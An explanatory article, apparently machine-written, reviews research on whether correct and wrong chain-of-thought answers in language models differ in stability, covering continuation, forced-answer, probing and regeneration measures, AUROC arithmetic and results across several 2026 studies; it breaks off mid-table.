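# Whether wrong answers in chain-of-thought reasoning are as stable as correct ones

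## What it means for an answer to be stable

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. On questions that take several steps, such as competition mathematics, these models usually do better if they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. Reasoning models are language models with extra training, usually by reinforcement learning, that makes them write long traces, often thousands of tokens.

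An answer is stable if, partway through a trace, almost any way of finishing the text would lead to it. Studies disagree on whether correct answers are more stable than wrong ones, partly because they measure different things and call them all stability.

### How a model produces a trace and an answer

The model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes from the question and the text so far. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, write this as c_t ~ LM(· | c_<t, x), where x is the question and c_<t is the trace so far. Once the trace c is complete, the model draws the answer y in the same way, from LM(· | c, x). The answer therefore depends on the random draws that produced the trace.

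A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At 0.6, which Bachmann and colleagues used, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two candidate tokens become about 66% and 34%. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding, and repeated runs should give the same trace.

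At ordinary settings, the same model can answer the same question with 46 on one run and 52 on the next. A single randomly chosen token can decide whether a solution uses algebra or geometry, or whether a minus sign is carried to the next line, and every later token builds on the result. Bachmann and colleagues concentrated on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, because current models still write very different traces for the same AIME question, and only some of those traces reach the right answer. A mixed problem is one on which repeated runs of the same model give at least one right and one wrong answer, which makes it possible to compare right and wrong traces on the same question.

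### Three ways to measure how settled an answer is

All the measurements start by cutting a trace at some point and keeping the first part, the prefix. They differ in what happens next.

One way to measure stability is to have the model finish a partial trace many times and count the answers. Bachmann and colleagues drew 128 continuations from each prefix. The share that ends in the correct answer is the prefix's potential, and the share that ends in the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong, is its stability. This takes a lot of compute, since each point on a curve requires 128 partial traces, but using fewer makes the estimates noisier. The standard error of a share estimated from N continuations is at most 0.5/√N, which is about 4 percentage points for 128 continuations and about 18 for the 8 that Wang and Zhu (2026) drew in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*.

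Another approach, which takes much less compute, is to stop the reasoning and force an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this for reasoning models. After each reasoning step, it inserts the marker that normally ends the thinking portion, adds the opening words of an answer, and samples what follows. A trace of n steps yields forced answers A_0, A_1, …, A_n, where A_0 comes from the question with no reasoning. Under this measure, an answer is settled once the forced answers stop changing.

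*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between available and stable answers in forced answering. An answer is available at a given point if the model can produce the correct answer when cut off there. It is stable only if it stays correct at every later cut. By this definition, a wrong answer that never changed would not be stable. It would also score zero on potential, so neither measure can detect a model that has settled on a mistake.

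Continuation and forcing can give different answers, as in this invented example. The problem is to count arrangements. The trace finds 37 of one kind, then 9 of another, and ends with the answer 46. Someone cuts the trace at four places and, at each one, forces an answer and separately draws 100 continuations.

| Share of trace kept | Forced answer | Continuations ending at 46 | Continuations ending at 37 | Continuations ending elsewhere |
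|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 35 | 10 | 55 |
| 20% | 37 | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| 60% | 37 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 46 | 99 | 0 | 1 |

At 20% of the trace, the forced answer is 37, the only total written so far, but 70 of 100 continuations go on to add the 9. The continuations show that 46 was the most likely outcome from the start, although the forced answers alone would suggest that the model settled on 37 and later dropped it. Both measurements are accurate, because forcing records what the model outputs if it must stop at that point, while continuation records where the reasoning usually leads.

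The table does not depend on which answer is correct. If the correct answer is 46, the potential at 20% is 0.70, the same as the stability. If the trace leaves out a kind of arrangement and the correct answer is actually 52, which only 8 of the 100 continuations reach, the stability is still 0.70 but the potential is 0.08.

The numbers 37 and 46 come from a real trace, which Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) recorded from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. When forced to answer every 64 tokens, the model gave 37 ten times in a row, but the trace later reached the correct answer, 46. Wang and Zhu cut a trace at 10% of its length on a problem that applies the function 2^x repeatedly. All 8 continuations reached the correct answer, 256, while the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value. Across the 500 mathematics problems they gave to one 32-billion-parameter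 model, at least 6 of 8 continuations from the 10% mark were correct on 70% of problems, while forced answers were correct on 34%. An early forced answer therefore does not reliably predict a trace's final answer.

The remaining approach predicts the model's eventual answer from its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each token, rather than from text it generates. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to make the prediction. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. Probes that used a single token performed near chance, but probes that pooled information from the whole prefix worked. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, both the probes and forced answers predicted the model's final choice with high accuracy from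 the beginning of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of both started much lower and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The probes were trained to predict the model's own final choice, so high accuracy does not mean the choice was correct.

Probes also have a confound, because a probe that seems to detect a decision may be detecting the next few words. When a model weighs several candidates in a trace, it writes their names, and just before each name the activations must carry the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same positions in traces from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a synthetic puzzle. Each position came immediately before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. The probe for the candidate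 about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%.

It is unclear how far this undermines the probing results. Han and colleagues found the reverse in a second setting, which used Qwen3-8B, MMLU questions and a probe that read the entire prefix. There, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two settings, so Han and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. Boppana and colleagues' set-up looks more like the second setting, which gives some reassurance about their result.

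### Agreement within a trace and agreement between runs

Self-consistency, also known as majority voting, is an older and better-known use of agreement that involves no cutting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 complete traces per question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent answer, which is the a that maximises Σ 1[a_i = a], where a_i is the answer of run i and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

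Voting across runs relies on correct traces tending to reach the same answer, even by different routes, while wrong traces reach many different answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rationale. The correct answer can win without a majority. If a model is right on 40% of runs and its errors divide evenly among six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and a large enough vote almost always picks the correct one. But if a single wrong answer gets 45% of runs, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that answer. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, point out that this typically happens on hard problems, where a single run succeeds less than half the time.

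Repeated agreement inside a single trace is weaker evidence. Mo and colleagues argue that each successive forced answer is based on a longer piece of the same text, so an early mistake carries into all of them and no other line of reasoning can outvote it. As evidence, ten identical forced answers are therefore closer to one independent answer than to ten.

Continuations from the same prefix are independent of one another after the cut, but they share everything before it, including any mistake. With an empty prefix they are fresh runs, so a trace's stability at its start equals the frequency of its answer among independent runs (35 in 100 in the invented example). As the prefix grows, stability depends more on what that trace has already written, so ten runs on one problem could each be 95% stable by their midpoints and still end in four different answers.

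### Scoring whether stability separates right from wrong

To test whether correct answers are more stable than wrong ones, researchers need a measure of how well a stability score separates the two groups. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

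For example, a problem might have five traces. Three are correct, with stabilities at the midpoint of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two are wrong, with 0.8 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong trace. The correct trace scores higher in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. An AUROC of 0.5 means stability does no better than chance at ranking correct traces above wrong ones, 1 means every correct trace scores higher than every wrong one, and anything below 0.5 means wrong traces tend to score higher.

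AUROC depends only on how traces rank by stability, so it can be high even when wrong answers are very stable. If every correct trace had a stability of 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.

The AUROC also depends on which traces are compared. For example, an easy problem might have three correct traces and one wrong one, all with stability 0.9, while a hard problem has one correct trace and three wrong ones, all with stability 0.3. Within each problem, stability doesn't distinguish correct traces from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the eight traces raises it to 0.75, only because the easy problem has both higher stability and more correct answers. Iwase and colleagues therefore compute the AUROC separately for each mixed problem and then average. Someone choosing between several answers to one question needs this within-problem figure.

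### The truncation test of 2023

The practice of cutting a trace short and forcing an answer comes from research on faithfulness, which is whether written reasoning accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 traces per question, cut each trace after every sentence and asked for the most likely answer. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. If the answer stopped changing as sentences were added, they took the later reasoning to be post-hoc, meaning that it was written after the conclusion was already inevitable.

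Results varied widely by task. On two sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark and on the similar OpenBookQA set, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) ran the same kind of test and also found that ordinary chains of thought often reached their final answer early. Both studies made the comparison with the model's own answer after the full trace, whether or not that answer was correct, and treated the results as evidence about faithfulness.

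The three tasks where truncation mattered least were also the ones the model did best on, with accuracies between 82% and 96% even without reasoning, while on AQuA it reached 43% with reasoning. This doesn't show that correct answers are more stable than wrong ones, because it compares easy tasks with hard ones. The pooled AUROC has the same flaw.

The result on TruthfulQA, another of the tasks, points the other way. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and the model was right 63% of the time with reasoning. Forced answers differed from the final one in only about 11% of cases, averaged over the length of the trace. Even if all of those mismatches fell on the 37% of traces that ended wrong, the wrong traces would still have matched their final answer about 70% of the time (0.11/0.37 is roughly 0.30). This rough bound comes from Lanham and colleagues' published averages, which do not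 separate right traces from wrong ones. It suggests that many wrong answers were already in place well before the reasoning ended. The averages cannot show whether right answers on the same questions were in place more often. The later experiments were designed to measure this by testing whether an answer that is settled early is more likely to be right.

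## The stability curves that raised the question

Bachmann and colleagues at Apple compared the stability of right and wrong answers in an appendix to their February 2026 paper on potential. In one paragraph, one formula and one figure, they claim that a model can settle on a wrong answer very early in its reasoning. The same passage appears in the version they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

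### The two formulas and what a curve costs

In symbols, the potential of a prefix c_<t on a question x with correct answer y* is:

pot(c_<t; x) = P(y = y*), where the rest of the trace and the answer y come from LM(· | c_<t, x)

Bachmann and colleagues estimate it from N continuations with final answers y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᴺ⁾:

pot_N(c_<t; x) = (1/N) Σ 1[y⁽ⁿ⁾ = y*]

For stability, the original trace's own answer y takes the place of y*:

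stable_N(c_<t; x, y) = (1/N) Σ 1[y⁽ⁿ⁾ = y]

If the original trace ended wrongly, the two measures count different continuations, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

Bachmann and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. The standard error of a stability s is √(s(1−s)/N), which for their 128 continuations is 0.044 at a stability of 0.5 and 0.027 at 0.9. Comparing two curves combines two such errors. When a right and a wrong trace both have a stability near 0.5, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.063, so a gap of less than about 0.12 at a single point could easily be chance.

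Continuations from late prefixes are short and those from early prefixes are nearly as long as the whole trace, so the average continuation is about half a trace long. A curve with K evenly spaced points and N continuations per point therefore requires generating about N·K/2 trace lengths. With 128 continuations per point and 15 points, that is 960 trace lengths, or 4.8 million tokens for a 5,000-token trace. Bachmann and colleagues used about 50 points for most of their figures, or 3,200 trace lengths per curve.

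The length allowed for each continuation also affects the curve. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran two small models on 89 problems from the MATH benchmark and allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. Under these limits, one model's traces had apparent breakthroughs, points after which most continuations suddenly succeeded. With an allowance of 4,096 tokens, the same problems were solvable from prefixes of just 16 tokens, which showed that the breakthroughs marked where the remaining work began to fit the allowance. Bulut then compared continuations with fresh attempts of the same total length. Only 1 of the 178 combinations of problem and model showed a benefit from the prefix that fresh computation could not replace.

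Bachmann and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They limited every run to about 32,000 tokens, including any prefix. The first point on each curve comes from fresh runs with the same limit, so it already provides the comparison Bulut asks for.

### The claim and the figure behind it

Bachmann and colleagues write that correct answers "do not necessarily always display higher stability", which they call somewhat surprising. They take this as a sign that models can become convinced of wrong answers very early. In the figure caption, they go further and describe the profiles of correct and wrong answers as similar across models and questions.

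The sentence in the text is a modest claim. A single wrong trace that is as stable as a right one is enough to make it true, even if correct answers are more stable on 95% of problems. The stronger claim that wrong and correct answers are similarly stable in general needs an average over many traces. Bachmann and colleagues' figure has profiles for Qwen2.5-1.5B on one AIME question and for Qwen2.5-7B on another, but they report no average gap, AUROC or count of the problems on which wrong answers were more stable. They class both models as non-thinking, so the figure contains no evidence about reasoning models.

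The figure does compare right and wrong traces on the same question, which is a strength. Bulut's results suggest that this matters a great deal. On 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignores the trace separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts correctness from a model's activations early in the trace. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 across problems but only 0.496, about chance, among traces of the same problem.

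Two questions are still very few, given how much traces vary. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measured this variation in sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. At each prefix they estimated the share of continuations that reached each answer. Potential and stability are each one of these shares. They also recorded the point in a trace after which a single answer always kept at least 80% of the continuations. The standard deviation of this point was 0.32 of the trace length within one model and one benchmark, and 0.16 between models.

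These numbers pool right and wrong traces, so they do not indicate which settle first. But when the spread is a third of the trace, a few curves from two questions could easily hide a real average difference or show one in the wrong direction. The figure is best read as showing that stable wrong answers exist, not how common they are. When Iwase and colleagues regenerated the ends of traces on a larger scale, correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones.

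### What every stability curve has to do

Some of the similarity between the profiles of right and wrong answers would appear whatever the models were doing. Each curve starts at the share of fresh runs that give its answer. By the end, the reasoning is complete and has usually stated the answer, so nearly every continuation repeats it and the stability is close to 1.

Between the two ends, the average curve has to rise. Bachmann and colleagues prove a version of this for potential. Their Proposition 1 states that, among traces that end correctly,

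E[pot(c_<t; x)] ≤ E[pot(c_<t+1; x)]

On average, each additional token raises the potential or leaves it unchanged. They connect this with the intuition that a chain of thought accumulates evidence for the right answer.

But the proof uses correctness only to divide finished runs into those that end correctly and those that do not. Any other division would work equally well, including one between runs that end in some answer a and runs that do not. Bachmann and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their argument.

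The reworked proof is short. Let f be the probability that the model ends in a from the current prefix, and let f′ be the same probability after one more token. Over all the tokens that the model might write next, the average of f′ is exactly f. Among the traces that go on to end in a, however, tokens that favour a are overrepresented. By Bayes' rule, a token that leads to a with probability f′ is f′/f times as common among those traces as among all traces. The average of f′ among them is therefore

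E[f′ · f′/f] = E[f′²]/f = f + Var(f′)/f

A variance cannot be negative, so the average cannot fall. It rises whenever the next token makes any difference to the chance of ending in a. (Bachmann and colleagues reach their inequality by a different route, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.)

Suppose a model begins its solution with step A or step B, each with probability 0.5. It ends in answer a with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B, and otherwise ends in answer b. Out of 100 traces, 50 begin with A, and 45 of those end in a. The other 50 begin with B, and 15 of those end in a. Of the 60 traces that end in a, 45 therefore have a stability of 0.9 after the first step and 15 have a stability of 0.3, for an average of 0.75.

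| Final answer | Stability before the first step | Stability after A | Stability after B | Average after the step, among traces with this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.625 |

The example does not specify which answer is correct, and its numbers would be the same either way. If b is correct, the wrong answer is more stable both before and after the first step. The average for b also rises more, by 0.225 compared with 0.15, because both answers have a variance of 0.09 and the variance is divided by the starting value, which is smaller for b. A rising curve, even a steep one, is therefore not evidence that an answer is correct.

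A rising stability curve is not evidence of reasoning either. A program could flip a coin eleven times, write down each result and answer with whichever side came up more often. Among the runs where it answered heads, the average stability would start at 0.5 and climb to 1, even though there was no problem to solve.

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves the underlying result, which is a general fact about probability. When a person updates her beliefs after seeing a signal, her probability for the true state of the world does not fall on average, whatever that state is. In a stability curve, the trace's eventual answer takes the place of the true state, but it is true only in the sense that the trace ends there.

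Francetich and Kreps also give an example that helps with reading single curves. Alice believes with probability 0.1 that a die is loaded, in which case it lands on 5 one time in five instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, a single throw has a four in five chance of not being a 5, which would lower her probability to about 0.096. A 5 would raise it to about 0.118. Her average probability after one throw is 0.10064, slightly above 0.1, even though most throws move it in the wrong direction.

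A stability curve can fall at most of its steps even if the average for its group rises. Proposition 1 limits only the average, so it doesn't conflict with the erratic curves that Bachmann and colleagues describe as going against it.

The proof covers cuts at a fixed number of tokens, but Bachmann and colleagues divide each trace into equal parts. The halfway point of a trace depends on its final length, and the proof does not allow cuts that depend on future tokens. An average curve plotted against percentages could therefore dip slightly in places. The inequality does not apply to forced answers, because they come from a prompt that the ordinary continuation would not contain.

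### Where right and wrong curves start

Since both curves must rise towards 1, any real difference between right and wrong answers must be in where the curves start and how quickly they climb. The starting point depends only on how common each answer is. If the model's most frequent answer is wrong, traces that end in it start with higher stability than traces that end in the right answer.

The comparison also depends on the choice of wrong traces. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 40% of fresh runs, one particular wrong answer on 45%, and three other wrong answers on 5% each. Three-quarters of the wrong traces then start at 0.45, above the correct ones at 0.40. But the average over all wrong traces is only 0.35 (0.75 × 0.45 plus 0.25 × 0.05), which is below the correct ones. A figure with a few traces from this question could accurately show either group starting higher.

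The starting value also helps interpret a claim of early conviction. A wrong answer with a stability of 0.8 after a tenth of the trace may have started at 0.78 or at 0.05. In the first case, the model favoured that answer before it wrote anything, and the opening of the trace added almost nothing. In the second, something in the opening steps, such as a misread condition, made the answer likely. Bachmann and colleagues' remark about models becoming convinced early in their reasoning fits the second case better, but a high curve alone is compatible with both.

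### Correct answers that stay unstable until late

Bachmann and colleagues have much more data on correct answers. They sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 questions of AIME 2024, kept the correct ones, and left out questions that a model always got right. For correct traces, potential equals stability, so their statistics on potential describe how stable correct answers are on hard questions.

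They looked for four patterns. An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points from one point to the next, not counting the last two steps. A tangent is a drop of at least 30 percentage points, which may be spread over several steps. A late spike, which they interpret as a guess, is a curve still below 5% at the second-to-last point. A curve is monotone if no single step lowers it by more than 10 percentage points.

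| Model | Reasoning model | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama3.1-8B | no | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama3.1-70B | no | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

The late spikes are the clearest evidence that a correct answer can be unstable until the end. In a fifth of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, at most 6 of the 128 continuations from the second-to-last point gave the trace's answer, even though little of the trace was left. In one trace with a late spike, from Qwen3-0.6B, the model reasoned at length without ever raising the potential. It then gave the correct answer but said in the text that this was a guess its reasoning did not support.

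How often late spikes occur depends heavily on the benchmark. On MATH-500, which has easier problems, they appeared in 0.9% to 1.8% of correct traces for all six models. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the three models tested had almost none. On GPQA-Diamond, where blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, Bachmann and colleagues raised the threshold from 5% to 25% and found late spikes in 19% of correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 17.6% of those from Llama3.1-8B.

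Rare answers produce a late spike whether they are right or wrong. If a model can only guess at a question and picks the right number 3% of the time, its correct traces will have a stability near 0.03 until the guess appears. Traces that end in a wrong number it picks equally often will have the same curve. Bachmann and colleagues did not count late spikes among wrong traces, so the table cannot show whether they are more common in correct or wrong traces.

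Other correct answers become likely early, then less likely, and then recover. Qwen2.5-7B produced an example on a geometry problem about a box. It expressed a radius in terms of the sides of the box and set up a minimisation, which steadily raised the potential. It then tried the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives too loose a bound for this problem, and the potential dropped sharply. In most continuations from that point, the model did not recover. In this trace, it worked out that two of the sides must be equal and found the root of a cubic equation, and both steps raised the potential again. The last rise came from simple arithmetic that the model usually got wrong.

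The step that settles an answer is often one a reader would not expect. In one AIME question, a woman walks nine kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. A Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for her speed, which is most of the conceptual work, but the potential barely changed. Most runs failed in the remaining steps, which were to substitute the speed, find t and add two numbers. A person reading the first half of this trace would probably think the correct answer was nearly certain, but its measured stability was still low.

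Most tangents in the table are too large to be sampling noise, since a drop of 30 points between two estimates near 50% is almost five standard errors. The low monotone figures are less reliable. If the true stability stayed at 50%, chance alone would produce a drop of more than 10 points at about 6% of steps, so a 20-point curve, which has 19 steps, would more likely than not show at least one false drop.

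Bachmann and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models have more tangents. This holds on MATH-500, where the figures are 35% and 40% for the two Qwen3 models and 11% to 23% for the rest. The AIME figures support it less clearly, because both Llama models had more tangents than Qwen3-32B.

Intermediate stabilities seem to be real, and not only an effect of small samples. Bulut drew just four continuations per point, and a prefix with a true success rate of 50% will produce at least three successes 31% of the time. To check the ambiguous results, Bulut raised the number of attempts to eight for 148 cases that had one to three successes. Of these, 55 had three to five successes out of eight. In the four new attempts alone, 58% of the cases again had a mixed result. These success rates measure potential, but for any trace that ended correctly they also measure stability.

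Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues classify both correct and wrong traces by whether the correct answer is the most likely one at each prefix. A correct trace is a rescue if the correct answer is not leading at the start but is at the end, a detour success if it leads at both ends but loses the lead in between, and a fragile success if another answer is still the most likely one at the last prefix. A wrong trace is called never discovered if the correct answer never leads, an escape if it leads at first and then loses the lead, and a failed rescue if it takes the lead partway and loses it again. In a stochastic miss, the correct answer is the most likely one at the end but the model happens to give another. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these patterns.

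A trace in which the correct answer never leads is not necessarily a case of early conviction, because its wrong answer may be unstable. If 30% of continuations give the trace's own wrong answer, 20% give the correct answer and the rest are spread over many others, the correct answer is not leading, but the wrong one has a stability of only 0.30. To identify a model that has settled on a mistake, a researcher needs to measure the stability of that wrong answer along the trace and the share of fresh runs that give it.

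## Regenerating the last quarter of a trace

Bachmann and colleagues' figure covers two questions, too few to tell whether correct answers are usually more stable than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues tested this on tens of thousands of traces from five reasoning models. They removed the last quarter of each trace, had the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the same answer. Every model repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones on every benchmark, though the size of the difference varied widely.

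### The experiment

The models were GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Nemotron3-30B and Nemotron2-9B from NVIDIA, and Ministral3-14B from Mistral. Three of the benchmarks are mathematics contests (HMMT February 2026, AIME 2025 and Brumo 2025). The fourth, FrontierScience-Olympiad, has 100 science problems with free-form answers. Each model wrote 128 traces per problem, except Ministral3-14B, which wrote 64. Each model then continued once from the first 75% of the tokens in each of its traces.

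If a is the original answer, ã the regenerated one, y* the correct one and τ the share of the trace that stays, the two reproduction rates are:

r_C(τ) = P(ã = a | a = y*)

r_W(τ) = P(ã = a | a ≠ y*)

Each trace gets one new ending, so its result is only a yes or a no, but the average over many traces estimates their mean stability at the cut. Iwase and colleagues calculated both rates for each mixed problem and then averaged them over problems. The table gives r_C first and r_W second, in percent.

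| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron3-30B | Nemotron2-9B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0 / 22.3 | 55.4 / 14.0 | 50.9 / 24.7 | 45.0 / 37.5 | 56.4 / 26.0 |
| HMMT Feb 2026 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 74.5 / 32.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 77.3 / 26.1 |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8 / 56.7 | 82.8 / 39.0 | 75.6 / 15.3 | 81.2 / 54.7 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

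The gap between the two rates ranges from 7.4 to 60.3 percentage points, with a median of about 40. Wrong answers still came back more than half the time in three of the 20 settings, and GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers on AIME 2025 came back more often than any other model's correct answers on FrontierScience-Olympiad. So no single cutoff for the return rate would separate correct from wrong answers across models and benchmarks.

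The figures for individual settings are also noisy. Each mathematics benchmark had only 17 to 26 mixed problems per model, all weighted equally. A problem that a model got wrong once in 128 runs therefore counts as much as one with 60 wrong traces, even though its wrong-answer rate can only be 0% or 100%. This noise could easily change the order of two neighbouring settings, but it is unlikely to explain why all 20 gaps are in the same direction.

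### What a returned answer is worth

For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC follows directly from the two rates. Take a random correct trace and a random wrong one from the same problem. The correct trace scores higher if its answer returns and the other does not, which has probability r_C(1 − r_W). If both answers return, or neither does, the two traces tie, and a tie counts as half. Adding these up gives:

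AUROC = r_C(1 − r_W) + ½[r_C·r_W + (1 − r_C)(1 − r_W)] = ½ + (r_C − r_W)/2

The same relation holds for averages over problems, because the last expression contains no products. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, it gives 0.5 + 0.437/2, or about 0.719, which matches the value Iwase and colleagues report.

The gap in the table is smallest for Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, and marking errors may account for much of the difference between this setting and the others. On every benchmark except AIME 2025, the model under test also judged whether two answers were equivalent, and a weak judge can miss that two expressions are the same. When Iwase and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same traces, the AUROC in this setting rose from 0.537 to 0.603, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 points instead of 7.

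An AUROC of about 0.7 is also weak evidence of how well stability would separate the traces if measured precisely. Suppose every correct trace had a stability of 0.66 and every wrong one 0.22. The AUROC would be 0.72 with one continuation per trace, but close to 1 with hundreds.

Bayes' rule turns the rates into the probability that an answer is right. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, this probability is r_C/(r_C + r_W) when the answer returns and (1 − r_C)/[(1 − r_C) + (1 − r_W)] when it does not.

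| Setting | AUROC | Probability right if the answer returns | Probability right if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 0.719 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 0.669 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 0.537 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

When GPT-OSS-120B regenerates the last quarter of a trace on AIME 2025, getting the same answer again is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because most wrong answers also recur. Not getting the same answer is much stronger evidence that the original was wrong, since this happens with fewer than 5% of correct answers.

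The starting odds matter as much as the rates. If a third of the answers to a FrontierScience-Olympiad problem are right, the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 2 before regeneration. Getting the same answer again multiplies those odds by 66.0/22.3, or about 3, which raises the probability that it is right to 0.60. All these figures apply average rates to a single problem, so they are only a rough guide.

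Regeneration usually predicted whether an answer was correct better than the model's own confidence did. Iwase and colleagues compared it with several confidence scores, including the average token-level confidence over the end of the trace and the model's rating of its own answer. Regeneration had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 settings. For Ministral3-14B, both of these confidence scores had AUROCs below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, which means the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. The main exception was Nemotron2-9B, whose self-rating beat regeneration on three benchmarks.

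### Common answers return more often

Some of the gap would exist even if the retained text had no effect on the answer. The variance formula from the previous section also applies to the first 75% of a trace. If f is the frequency of an answer among fresh runs, and s is its probability from a particular prefix, its return rate is:

r = f + Var(s)/f

Suppose a model gives the right answer on 60% of fresh runs and each of eight wrong answers on 5%. If the retained text made no difference, a trace that ended in the right answer would reach it again 60% of the time, and a trace that ended in a wrong answer would reach that same answer again 5% of the time. This 55-point gap corresponds to an AUROC of 0.775, which is higher than in 19 of the 20 settings. Counting the answers from ordinary runs would give the same information.

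The formula is exact only for cuts at a fixed number of tokens. Comparing the average accuracy of regenerated and original answers is a way to check how well it applies to cuts at 75% of the trace. If the cut makes no difference, the two should be about equal. Iwase and colleagues found that they agreed within a few percentage points in most settings. The clearest exception was Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 90% to 77% after regeneration, so its reproduction rates may reflect some effect of restarting the model as well as stability.

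This check also shows that when regeneration changes a wrong answer, the new answer is not necessarily right. Accuracy stays the same only if as many traces change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In an example from Iwase and colleagues, the new ending of a wrong trace continues the same faulty reasoning. They note that such an ending may also reach a different wrong answer.

When problems are sorted by difficulty, r_C rises in every model with the share of runs that are right, which shows the effect of answer frequency. A logistic regression, in which the log-odds of a return rise linearly with that share, gave slopes between 2.7 and 5.2. A slope of 4 means that the odds of a correct answer returning are about seven times as high on a problem the model gets right 75% of the time as on one it gets right 25% of the time. Some increase is inevitable, since r_C can hardly be lower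 than the frequency of the correct answer.

For wrong answers, eight of the ten slopes were indistinguishable from zero. Wrong answers generally recurred less often on science problems than on mathematics problems. Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may be internally consistent miscalculations, while errors in science reflect more diffuse gaps in knowledge, but they did not test this.

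They also found that correct answers returned more often than wrong ones on problems the model gets right less than half the time. Frequency could still explain this, because a correct answer can be the most common one even when the model gives it less than half the time.

### Earlier cuts

A cut at 75% measures stability late in a trace, when much of the reasoning is done and the answer may already be written. An earlier cut would make it easier to detect a model whose answer becomes fixed early. Iwase and colleagues tried cutting earlier with one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The table again gives r_C first and r_W second, in percent.

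| Benchmark | 75% of the trace kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 55.4 / 14.0 | 48.1 / 8.6 | 45.0 / 5.9 |
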